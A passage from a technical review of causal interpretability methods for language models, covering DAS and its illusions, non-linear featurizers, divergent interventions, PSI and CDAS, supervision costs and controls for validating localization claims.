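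This matters for ROME, which rewrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights. Hase and colleagues had found that these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35, such an edit closely resembles an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention had almost no effect without its disconnected part. A successful edit can therefore work by opening an unused path, so it doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

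### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the label "interpretability illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that vectors naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a good explanation may include some of this variation.

Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns the input *x* into the hidden vector (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals *x*. Makelov and colleagues regard the third number as the true carrier of the input, and the diagonal of the first two numbers as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the removal test to the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), which splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the full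 direction gives the output 5, but the second part alone gives only 1.8, so the "faithful" direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

That calculation depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe a swap along the subspace which that part spans, and this requires a direction of length one. Rescaling the part to that length brings the output back to 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. Removing the disconnected part fails to identify the illusion with or without rescaling, even in the network meant to illustrate it. The illusory diagonal also keeps its full effect after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, twice as much as the faithful direction. The case against the MLP direction in GPT-2 is better supported, because it also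 relies on the whole-vector swap and the random weights.

The two groups agree on the basic measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They treat 4% as a failure to find anything, since the model gets over 90% of these sentences right. They also object to measuring the fall in preference, because a swap that lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% roughly halves the preference without changing the answer.

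Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by noting that the model normally gives the correct name about 33 times the probability of the incorrect one. Several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer. This is a good reason to measure partial effects, but an investigator who relied on IIA would not have accepted the MLP direction.

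Wu and colleagues' criticism of the facts experiment is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. This test can confirm only the hypothesis "return the source's answer", and many directions could pass it. So neither of the main experiments found a subspace that achieved a high IIA on many unseen pairs through an unused path. The two-coordinate example shows that this is possible, but these experiments don't show how often it happens.

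Another interpretation is that the MLP does carry the signal, but in two subspaces that normally cancel each other out. In the two-coordinate example, these would be the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), which push the second coordinate by equal and opposite amounts until a swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, partly because they expect to find such directions in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. It would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the computation.

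Part of the disagreement is about what DAS is supposed to show. Swapping the subspace does control the output, so there is no illusion if that is all DAS is meant to show. But researchers who use DAS to explain a network usually want to claim that the network ordinarily conveys the concept through that subspace, which is false in the two-coordinate example.

### A featurizer that does the work itself

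DAS can at least only rotate the hidden vector. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the featurizer can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm can then match any network perfectly under interchange interventions, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
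- Different inputs produce different hidden vectors in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden vector that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable for language models, although the second and third can fail in some settings.

The carry in 17+25 shows how a featurizer can use this freedom. Each input has its own hidden vector, so the featurizer can store the input's carry in one coordinate and a code for the whole addition problem in the others. If the investigator then copies in the carry from 30+47, the coordinates hold the code for 17+25 with a carry of 0, a combination that no real input produces. The inverse function can therefore map this combination to any unused hidden vector, including one that makes the network output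 32.

The same procedure works for every pair, so the IIA is 100%. But the featurizer, not the network, finds the carry and combines it with the rest of the problem. The network only needs to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce each answer.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent can find such featurizers in practice. They used reversible neural networks, which can represent complicated functions and have an exact inverse. On the equality task from the original DAS experiments, linear featurizers did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear featurizers did almost perfectly in all three layers, so their scores gave no evidence about location. They scored over 80% even in a network with random weights.

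Sutter and colleagues got more extreme results with language models. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the same kind of sentences about two people. The causal variable was which of the two names was repeated. With a non-linear featurizer, randomly initialized models of every size reached an IIA of 100%, even though they can't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

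The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer featurizer scored almost perfectly before, at and after that point, while a linear featurizer's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

The theorem proves that a perfect featurizer exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on different names, the featurizer's IIA on the test sentences was low, which suggests that it had learned something about particular names instead of a general variable. But the high scores in the random models also came from held-out examples, so testing on new pairs is not enough if they closely resemble the training pairs.

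### Is it principled to allow only linear maps?

Limiting the featurizer to linear maps rules out the lookup trick. A rotation treats every hidden vector in the same way, so it can't single out the vector for 17+25 and give it a special code. Linear features also matter because attention heads and MLPs can directly read information that lies in a linear subspace. These components normalize the residual stream, a step that is nearly linear in practice, and then multiply it by a matrix. They may need further computation to extract information from a more complicated arrangement.

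This makes linearity a sensible working assumption, though the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found information stored non-linearly. They say their own results make linear representations look more plausible, but that they can't formally justify this intuition. They also found that linear featurizers sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear featurizer may learn part of the task.

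An investigator therefore has to choose between a restricted featurizer, which may miss the variable, and a flexible one, which may produce the variable even if the network doesn't contain it. Researchers had the same problem with probes and never settled how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear. Restricting the featurizer to linear maps also doesn't answer the previous objection, because a swap along a diagonal is itself linear.

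The benchmark's organizers faced this problem in a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two entries from one team that extended DAS. One applied a non-linear function, tanh, to the features, and the other used both tanh and a small MLP. The scores are IIA percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, and a dash means the team made no entry.

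| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With MLP and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Answer position | 77 | – | 81 |
| Carry | 54 | 53 | – |

The improvement for a city's country is large. DAS closes 16% of the gap between the no-change score of about 50 and a perfect score, and the new methods close 40%. But Arad and colleagues warn that expressive featurizers may be able to find almost any feature, including ones that aren't in the model. They ask for more controls before anyone concludes that these features are part of the model.

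The warning may apply less to these entries than to the featurizers in Sutter and colleagues' study. According to Arad and colleagues, the team used the MLP only during training. If the featurizer the team tested was an ordinary rotation, standard DAS could also have represented the solution, and the improvement came from finding a better subspace. The simpler method did just as well on city facts and gained nothing on the carry, so the results don't look like those of a method that can fit any variable. A test on a randomly initialized Llama would be better evidence than either observation.

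### Hidden vectors that no input produces

The diagonal swap and the lookup trick both work by putting the network into a state it never reaches by itself. Ordinary interchange interventions can do this too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often this happens and when it matters.

Suppose the natural hidden vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), both on the edge. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that some pair will always produce a vector outside the natural set unless the natural vectors fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinates being swapped.

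They found the same thing in practice with three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing vectors with an SAE, and using Boundless DAS on the price-check task. In each case, the altered vectors differed from the natural ones more than natural vectors differ from each other. They measured this with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another.

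A difference of this kind may be harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive, replacing 3 with 1 makes no difference to the output, even if 1 never occurs together with the vector's other values. Formally, a change *v* is harmless to a claim about the output if

$$\psi(h + v) = \psi(h)$$

for all the hidden vectors *h* of interest, where $\psi$ stands for the rest of the network. The same change may still matter for a claim about what happens inside one of those later layers. Whether a divergence is harmful therefore depends on the claim.

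Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case. A small network has three units,

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),
\end{aligned}$$

and assigns an input to class A if their sum is positive. The natural vectors for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). None of the four activates the third unit.

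The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which moves the input into class A, but only by activating the third unit. Adding it to the other class B vector also moves that input into class A, but by activating the first unit, which one natural class A vector also activates. An investigator who looked only at the outputs would count both as successes and not see that they depend on different units.

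Such a change can also pass every test in one setting and behave differently in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. The altered first vector stays in class A while that signal is low, but switches to class C at 0.9, a level at which no natural vector would switch.

A possible remedy is to move the altered vector to the nearest mixture of natural class A vectors. In the example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the third unit switches off. Grant and colleagues conclude that the original effect depended on leaving the natural range. But this vector is the average of the two class A vectors, and the network doesn't assign it to class A either. A mixture of natural vectors may not be natural, so the correction can replace one artificial state with another.

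They also tried changing the training of DAS. For each swap, they average natural hidden vectors that already have the intended combination of variable values. They then train the subspace so that the altered vector $\hat{h}$ is close to this average, $h_{\text{CL}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}})\right).$$

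The constant $\epsilon$ sets the weight given to this closeness. On the price-check task, small values of $\epsilon$ made the altered vectors more natural without lowering IIA. This is reassuring because it shows that the divergence wasn't necessary for the high score, but it doesn't prove that the original swaps were harmless.

In a separate experiment on artificial data, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with only a version of the added term. The distance from natural vectors fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% in both cases. The resulting subspaces worked better on classes from a different part of the data, and across runs, subspaces with less divergence tended to transfer better. Investigators therefore have a practical reason to measure divergence even when IIA is high. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to identify harmful divergence, and that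 reducing the size of the divergence doesn't guarantee that unused paths stay inactive.

The remedy can also conflict with the purpose of the test, because some hypotheses can only be tested with unnatural combinations. For example, setting the carry in 17+25 to 0 while keeping the ones digits 7 and 5 gives a combination that no addition problem has. The investigator could average over problems such as 11+21, which has the same tens digits, no carry and the predicted answer of 32. But the network might still hold the original 7 and 5 at that point, which would make the average the wrong target.

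### More than one subspace can pass

Even without these problems, a successful swap would not identify a unique subspace. In the toy network that outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, each direction in the table below passes the test for a base of 1 and a source of 5, and for every other pair.

| Direction, before scaling to length one | Hidden vector after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
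| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (0, 2, 1) | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Infinitely many other directions also pass. Any direction $v = (v_1, v_2, v_3)$ of length one passes if $(v_1 + v_3)(2v_2 + v_3) = 1$, and the solutions form continuous curves. This ambiguity differs from the one in the carry plane, where rotating the axes left the subspace and the intervention unchanged. Here the subspaces differ, and so do the hidden vectors that result from intervening on them.

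Further criteria narrow the choice but lead to different answers. Only (1, 0, 1) keeps the network in a natural state, but it includes the first number, which doesn't affect the output. Every part of (0, 2, 1) affects the output, but this direction activates the second number, which is normally 0. Makelov and colleagues prefer (0, 0, 1) because it follows the path from input to output through individual units. They acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates can make the illusory diagonal the direction that follows such a path. Wu and colleagues treat the toy network as a case in which more than one description is correct.

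Several algorithms can also match the same network, as Méloux and colleagues show in work that Sutter and colleagues cite.

A high IIA on unseen pairs shows that, for inputs like the tested ones, changing this subspace changes the output as the algorithm predicts. With a linear featurizer and varied test pairs, this is substantial evidence, since most hypotheses would fail the test. Claiming that the network normally uses the subspace also requires evidence about where the information comes from and which components read it.

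Makelov and colleagues had such evidence for their residual-stream direction. Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads that produce the signal, and those heads write to this direction. Makelov and colleagues also used the model's attention scores, without DAS, to calculate the direction to which the name-reading heads are most sensitive. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Still, a similarity of 0.78 corresponds to an angle of almost 40 degrees, and swapping along the second direction changed 45% of the answers, compared with 75% for the first. Even in this well-studied case, the evidence supports a claim about roughly where the signal lies, but doesn't single out one exact direction.

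## How much supervision does each method need, and what is it worth?

Getting causal evidence from DAS takes a good deal of preparation before training. The investigator needs a causal model, pairs of base and source inputs, and the output that the causal model predicts after each swap. The correct answers to the original questions are also needed, because Mueller and colleagues drop every pair in which the network gets either input wrong. The investigator must also choose which layers and token positions to search.

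The filter can remove a lot of data. Gemma-2-2B gets 65% of the benchmark's addition questions right, so the filter would keep only 42% of the pairs if the model's mistakes on the two inputs were independent. Choosing where to search can also require the correct answers. For multiple-choice questions, the benchmark searches at the last token of the prompt and at the letter of the correct option, and finding that letter requires knowing which option is correct.

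The work needed to write the causal model depends on the task. For addition, the model is an algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the benchmark's causal model looks up the position of the correct option in a table instead of working it out, so the investigator needs little more than an answer key.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) lists what an investigator needs in order to use several methods, including HyperDAS and concept DAS (CDAS), a variant of DAS for steering. The table below adds to that list the places to search and two ways of using an SAE.

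| Method | Hypothesis | Pairs of inputs | Expected output | Use of correct answers | Places to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Causal model | Built for the variable | From the causal model | Targets and filter | Layers and positions |
| HyperDAS | Causal model and a description in words | Built for the variable | From the causal model | Targets and filter | Layers |
| CDAS | Prompts that elicit the concept | Contrasting prompts | The network's own output | Sorting the prompts | Layers and positions |
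| Mask on SAE units | Causal model | Built for the variable | From the causal model | Targets and filter | Layers and positions |
| SAE alone | None | None | None | None | Layers |

The mask also needs a trained SAE. Training an SAE takes only a large collection of text, but it doesn't test a claim about any variable.

### Examples and pairs

The benchmark's training sets contain 110 examples for the multiple-choice task, 2,251 school science questions from the easier part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), 34,400 additions, and 100,000 examples for city facts (RAVEL). Mueller and colleagues didn't always train on the full set. For city facts they used about 30,000 examples, once each. For the multiple-choice task they used about 300, eight times each. This is more than 110 because every question comes with several altered versions.

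These numbers are a poor guide to the labour involved. A program can list all pairs of two-digit numbers and put each into six wordings, so adding another thousand additions takes almost no work. The multiple-choice questions ask about the colour of an object, so they require objects whose colour people agree on, such as bananas.

Designing the pairs is harder than producing many of them. Mueller and colleagues first tested DAS on addition pairs designed to differ only in the carry, and it seemed to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token. But the tens digit of the answer always changes along with the carry in those pairs. When they switched to random pairs, the search failed completely, and they concluded that DAS had probably found the tens digit.

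### The cost of searching

DAS works at one layer and one token position at a time. The benchmark has three variables for city facts, with two positions to test for each. A full search therefore takes 3 × 2 × 26 = 156 training runs for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and 192 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32.

The benchmark avoids a further search by fixing the size of each subspace in advance, at 16 dimensions for the carry and one eighth of the hidden vector for a city attribute. Trying four sizes with three random seeds each would take 1,872 runs on Gemma-2 instead of 156. HyperDAS, by Sun and colleagues, removes the search over positions but not over layers.

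A single run takes fairly little compute. Muratore and Mathis trained 1,188 subspaces on the benchmark with a method close to DAS, and their whole project, including experiments they don't report, took about 200 GPU-hours. The average run therefore took about ten minutes at most. At that rate, 156 runs would take about a day on one GPU.

An SAE needs much more training up front than DAS, but many projects can then use it. Mueller and colleagues used two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, instead of training their own. Paulo and Belrose trained each of their SAEs on 8 billion tokens to cover just one layer of Pythia-160M, a far smaller model than the ones in those collections. If a DAS run uses 30,000 pairs of 20-token prompts, it processes 1.2 million tokens, and all 156 runs together process about 190 million, less than a fortieth of the data for that one SAE. Token counts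 somewhat overstate the difference in computation, because DAS has to send gradients back through the network for every example, while an SAE trains on recorded hidden vectors.

Sharing an SAE doesn't shorten the search for a known variable. The investigator still has to train a new mask for each variable, layer and position, so masks on SAE units also take 156 runs for city facts on Gemma-2. The SAE reduces this work only if somebody can find the right unit by reading descriptions, and a language model would have to write and test a description for each of 851,968 units (32,768 in each of 26 layers). Describing only the units that a mask has picked takes less work, but by then the investigator has already supplied the causal model and the pairs.

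### Taking the targets from the network

DAS trains on one fixed answer per pair, which may not be the answer the network finds most probable. *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026) gives the example "New York is in the country of", which a network could reasonably complete with "the U.S.", "the United States" or "America". CDAS instead trains a subspace so that, after the swap, the base run gives the expected answer the same probabilities as the network does on the source input.

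This works when the variable is close to the output, but it fails for the position of the correct option. In Bao's example, the base has options A to D and C is correct, while the source has options E to H and F is correct. Copying the position from the source should make the network answer B, the second option of the base. But B isn't among the source's options, so the source run gives B almost no probability, and its output provides almost no signal towards B.

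Bao's test results on Gemma-2-2B are consistent with this analysis. In the multiple-choice task, CDAS averages 89% across layers for the answer token and 63% for the position, compared with 95% and 77% for DAS. On the ARC questions, it averages 42% for the position, no better than the 43% for copying the full vector. After reviewers of the original paper pointed out the problem, Bao reclassified CDAS as a steering method that can't locate variables inside a computation.

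Muratore and Mathis also read their targets from the network, but their Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI) compare the options by position in the list instead of by letter. They observe that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is based only on the output that a causal model predicts, not on the steps leading to it. The investigator therefore replaces the causal model with a "semantic program", which lists the possible answers for each prompt and gives a rule for what a swap should do to them.

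Their main example asks about the colour of coconuts. The options have the labels X, C, P and A, and the second, brown, is correct. The list of possible answers is simply (X, C, P, A), and writing it requires no knowledge of coconuts. The network then supplies its probabilities for these answers, from which PSI computes

$$Z(x) = \sum_i p(o_i \mid x), \qquad q_i(x) = \frac{p(o_i \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

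where $o_i$ is the *i*-th answer in the list for prompt *x*. If the network gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05, then $Z$ is 0.85, which means that the list captures most of the network's output. The "reading" *q* is (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), so the network strongly favours the second option.

Suppose a source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and the network favours the fourth option. The simplest rule is to replace the base's reading with the source's, after which the network should favour the base's fourth label, A. This target makes sense for the base even though the two prompts use different letters, because both readings list the options in order. CDAS has no step that turns the source's reading into a target for the base.

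City facts need a rule with a switch, because a swap should change the answer only when the base asks about the targeted attribute:

$$\tau = \gamma(b)\,q(s) + (1-\gamma(b))\,q(b).$$

Here $\tau$ is the target reading, and $\gamma(b)$ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the attribute and 0 otherwise.

Training works as in DAS, but with randomly paired prompts and a different loss. For most tasks the loss is

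$$\mathcal{L}(U) = \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{KL}\left(\tau \,\middle\|\, q(h')\right),$$

where $q(h')$ is the reading after the swap and KL is a measure of difference that is zero when the two readings match. For addition, whose answers can span several tokens, the loss also rewards a high total probability for the listed answers.

The investigator still has to supply a hypothesis. An investigator who lists the options in order is assuming that the variable is a position. To look for the answer token instead, Muratore and Mathis use a list of the 26 letters. The benchmark's causal model for multiple-choice questions was little more than an answer key, so on this task PSI mainly replaces the answer key and the list of pairs.

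### What a counterfactual dataset adds

Muratore and Mathis compared PSI with the published DAS scores for 12 combinations of model and variable on the multiple-choice, ARC and addition tasks. At its best layer, PSI equals or beats DAS in ten and trails by about a point in the other two. But PSI trained for longer. On the multiple-choice task, its runs on Gemma-2 made 768 updates, while the benchmark's settings give DAS about 40.

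Muratore and Mathis therefore retrained DAS with the same number of updates and training examples. They used the last token at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, with the position of the correct option as the variable. DAS then scored 91.7% and PSI 90.2%, while a version of PSI also designed to preserve the total probability of the listed answers scored 92.0%. The standard deviations over three seeds are between 0.5 and 1.4 points, so none of the three is clearly better.

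At the same place, Muratore and Mathis tested separately what the pairs and the predicted answers contribute. The benchmark's list pairs 108 base prompts with sources from a further set of prompts. They kept these pairs, shuffled which source went with which base, or ignored the list and drew sources at random.

| Source for each base | Training target | IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in the benchmark | Predicted answer | 91.40 |
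| Benchmark's sources, shuffled | Predicted answer | 90.06 |
| As in the benchmark | Network's reading | 89.94 |
| Benchmark's sources, shuffled | Network's reading | 89.87 |
| Random, from the 108 base prompts | Network's reading | 84.24 |
| Random, with 383 prompts as bases and sources | Network's reading | 90.84 |

Shuffling lowers the score by 1.34 points when the target is the predicted answer and by 0.07 when it is the network's reading. Restricting the sources to the 108 base prompts lowers it by another 5.63 points. PSI needs no pair list, so it can use all 383 prompts that the network answers correctly, and it then comes within 0.6 points of the fully supervised version. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the list is useful mainly because it provides a wide choice of sources.

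The test set has 122 usable pairs, so each pair accounts for about 0.8 points. A loss of 1.34 points amounts to fewer than two pairs, and a loss of 5.63 points to about seven. The ordering is plausible, but an experiment on one model, one task and one layer can't establish it for other variables.

The experiment also measures only how much the pairs help in training. Every score in the table comes from the benchmark's own test pairs, with answers predicted by a causal model. The failed search for the carry shows that badly chosen test pairs can make a score misleading, and random pairing during training does not prevent this.

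The methods also differ in a way the overall score doesn't show. The most informative test pairs are those that differ in both the letters and the position of the correct option, because copying the letter and copying nothing both fail on them. On these pairs, DAS scored 85.6% and PSI 79.3%. On a slightly different selection of 44 pairs, DAS produced the base's letter at the source's position 77% of the time and PSI 67%. These samples are small, and a version of PSI trained only on the network's top answer came closer to DAS, at 73%. The gap may therefore come from PSI's softer target rather than its lack of a causal model.

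The two methods found subspaces that behave alike when the options are relabelled. Muratore and Mathis tested this with the trained subspaces frozen. With lowercase letters in both questions, the swap always worked. With digits in the source and the original letters in the base, it worked on 92–96% of pairs. With digits in the base, it worked on only 45–49%, although the network answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The network evidently doesn't rely on this subspace alone when the options are labelled with digits, and more supervision didn't reveal what else it uses.

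### Questions the network gets wrong

On the multiple-choice task, removing the correctness filter from PSI's training lowered its score by 0.9 points on Gemma-2-2B and 1.8 on the smaller Qwen-2.5-0.5B. But without the filter, an answer key and the network's own answers are no longer interchangeable as training targets.

If the correct answer to a source question is the second option but the network would choose the third, its hidden vector presumably represents the third. Training with the answer key still rewards a subspace for making the base run choose the second, which pushes the subspace away from what the network represents.

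Muratore and Mathis tested this on ARC, with 2,241 training questions. Gemma-2-2B answers 79.7% of these correctly. They trained subspaces on four kinds of target and tested them on 589 pairs of new questions. The score is the share of swaps after which the base run gives the option the network had chosen on the source question. In 111 of the pairs, the network had answered the source question wrongly.

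| Training target | All pairs (%) | Source answered wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network's full reading (PSI) | 94.8 | 85.9 |
| Network's top answer and its probability | 95.2 | 84.7 |
| Network's top answer only | 92.9 | 79.3 |
| Correct answer | 92.4 | 72.1 |
| No swap | 25.6 | 30.6 |

On questions the network gets wrong, PSI scores 13.8 points higher than training on the correct answers. About half of this gain, 7.2 points, comes from using the network's answer instead of the correct one. Keeping the network's confidence in that answer adds 5.4 points, and keeping the probabilities of the other options adds 1.2. The exact sizes are uncertain because the score from training on correct answers has a standard deviation of 5.6 points over three seeds.

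On the benchmark's own score, which rewards correct answers, the order reverses: the subspace trained on correct answers scores 71.5% and PSI scores 70.0%, though the difference is about as large as the variation between seeds. Training on each kind of target gives better results on the score that resembles it. Agreement with the network's own choice is the more relevant score here, because a localization claim is about what the network represents, including when it is mistaken.

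### Requesting an answer directly

Once the investigator has listed the possible answers, it is also possible to request one without a source input. Muratore and Mathis add a small controller that compares the requested reading with the current one and computes a change within the learned subspace:

$$\zeta = G\left[\mathrm{lo}(\tau^{*}) - \mathrm{lo}(q(b))\right].$$

Here lo converts a reading into log-odds, $\tau^{*}$ is the requested reading, and *G* is a matrix that Muratore and Mathis train together with the subspace. At the multiple-choice site, the network gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time. The same controller achieved 81.7% in a frozen DAS subspace and 83.9% in one made of principal components. Principal components were therefore slightly better than DAS for control, although they locate this variable less well. Training for control lowered PSI's IIA by 1.9 points, so Muratore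 and Mathis omit that training when they only want to locate a variable.

For the carry, control was much weaker. The network gave the requested answer 64% of the time, when chance would be 50%.

### Where the saving is small

Multiple-choice questions suit PSI unusually well because each prompt contains its own short list of possible answers. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that, for a more abstract variable, it may be hard to write a list that has a clear meaning and captures much of the network's probability.

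The carry is already a harder case. For 47+28, the list contains 75, the sum with the carry, and 65, the sum without it. Writing the list requires adding the numbers and knowing what a carry does, which is most of the causal model. The results are also hard to interpret. At one layer of Gemma-2, the swap made the network rank the intended sum above the other in 71% of cases, but the network wrote the intended sum in only 46%. In many of the remaining cases, it wrote a number that wasn't on the list.

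On city facts, PSI scores lower than DAS for all three attributes in both models. At its best layers in Gemma-2, it reaches 80% for continent, 60% for country and 64% for language, compared with 85%, 67% and 70% for DAS. Averaged over the layers of Llama-3.1, it scores 64% for continent, while a random subspace scores 62% and DAS scores 75%.

The list for this task contains every continent, country and language in the data, and the network often spreads its probability over many of them. When Muratore and Mathis asked for a city's continent, the network ranked the correct one first for only 43.8% of prompts. A causal model would have supplied the right continent every time. PSI also needs an extra question here, because some source prompts are ordinary sentences that mention a city without asking about any attribute. PSI's targets can be no clearer than the network's answers, so having the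 answer key adds several points on this task.

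## What does it take to validate a localization claim?

Muratore and Mathis trained a subspace without a causal model, but they still needed the benchmark's causal model and test pairs to evaluate it. Any feature needs such a test, whether it comes from DAS, a mask on SAE units or a person reading unit descriptions. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on one set of pairs isn't enough, because it can have several explanations besides the intended one.

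| Check | What it rules out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New names, objects or wordings in the test pairs | The feature works only on examples like those in training | More prompts to write, no extra training |
| Random subspace of the same size | Any subspace that large would score as well | Test runs only |
| Copying the full vector | Choosing the right place explains the score by itself | Test runs only |
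| The same procedure on an untrained network | The search creates the effect | Repeats the training |
| Pairs where the output should stay the same | The feature carries other information too | More pairs |
| Rival causal models | Another variable explains the same outputs | A search for each rival, and pairs on which the rivals disagree |
| Several seeds | The result depends on a lucky starting point | Multiplies the training |

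Three of these checks require further training, but an investigator can limit them to the place named in the claim. Testing the main hypothesis, one rival and an untrained network with three seeds each takes nine runs, or about an hour and a half at ten minutes per run. Repeating the whole search for city facts under all these conditions would take 1,404 runs on Gemma-2-2B, or almost ten days on one GPU. The limited test slightly favours the main hypothesis, because its place was chosen from many and the controls are tested only there.

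### What a score should be compared with

Whether an IIA of 62% is good evidence or none depends on how well random subspaces score. Muratore and Mathis tested random subspaces of the same size as those DAS uses on the benchmark. For city facts in Gemma-2, the random subspaces scored up to 62% for continent, 51% for country and 55% for language. The continent figure is well above 50%, probably because many pairs of cities share a continent, so the answer doesn't need to change.

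*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024), which uses DAS to look for the hidden rules of a game inside neural networks, corrects for this by reporting

$$\frac{\text{IIA} - B}{1 - B},$$

where *B* is the score with no intervention. The score of a random subspace can serve as *B* too. With a floor of 62%, the best DAS score for continent, 85%, becomes 61%. With an assumed floor of 50%, it would become 70%.

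In some tests, making no swap already gives the maximum score. One of the benchmark's variables is the identity of the repeated name in sentences about two people. Changing it affects how strongly the model should prefer one name, but not which name it should choose. Muratore and Mathis therefore found an IIA of 100% with no swap. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the task on the difference between the two names' logits instead.

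The random subspace has to be the same size as the learned one because a larger subspace copies more of the source. For the answer token in multiple-choice questions, DAS uses half the dimensions of the hidden vector, and its best score on Gemma-2 is 97%. A random half scores at most 28%, so size can't explain the DAS score. Copying the full vector scores 100% on the same variable, so in this case we can learn little about the subspace from the high score.

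### New examples, selection and untrained networks

A test on new pairs of familiar names can fail to show that a feature depends on those particular names. For the sentences about two people, Mueller and colleagues used 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. They split these into four non-overlapping groups, one each for the training set, the validation set and the two test sets. Most of the extra work was collecting the names and checking that each one is a single token in every model.

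The investigator also needs separate data for choosing among runs. Wu and colleagues report the best of three seeds in their price-check study. Keeping the best run is reasonable, but if the investigator chooses and scores it on the same pairs, its score will tend to be too high.

Choosing among places can have a larger effect. Suppose an investigator tests two token positions in each of Gemma-2's 26 layers on 122 pairs, and the true IIA is 50% everywhere. If the errors at the 52 places were independent, the best place would score about 60% on average. Using the same pairs at every place correlates the errors, which reduces this upward bias. Scoring the chosen place on a second set of pairs removes it.

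*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) follows this stricter procedure. It uses Boundless DAS to search for the carry in four-digit addition in two checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. It runs the search with three seeds, selects the best one on a tuning set, and tests only that one on held-out problems. The pairs are also strict, because a successful swap must change one digit of the answer and no others. A swap that copies additional information is therefore likely to fail.

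Copying the two winning subspaces produced the predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of the held-out problems, even though each subspace took up just over half of the hidden vector. Their scores on the tuning set were also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so overfitting to that set doesn't explain the failure.

A random subspace is an incomplete control for DAS because it involves no search. To control for the search, the investigator has to train DAS again on a network with random weights. Such a network can't do the task, so the investigator also has to turn off the usual filter, which keeps only pairs the network answers correctly and would leave few or none. A high score would mean that DAS can produce the effect without a learned variable, as Sutter and colleagues' non-linear featurizers did. Muratore and Mathis ran most of the other checks but don't report this one.

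A control that takes less work is to test a location that can't contain the variable. Wu and colleagues also trained at the token just before the price. Alpaca processes text from left to right, so its activations at that token can't encode whether the price is above the lower limit, and a high score there would point to a fault in the method. This control doesn't work for the price range, which appears earlier in the prompt.

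### Choosing pairs that separate the hypotheses

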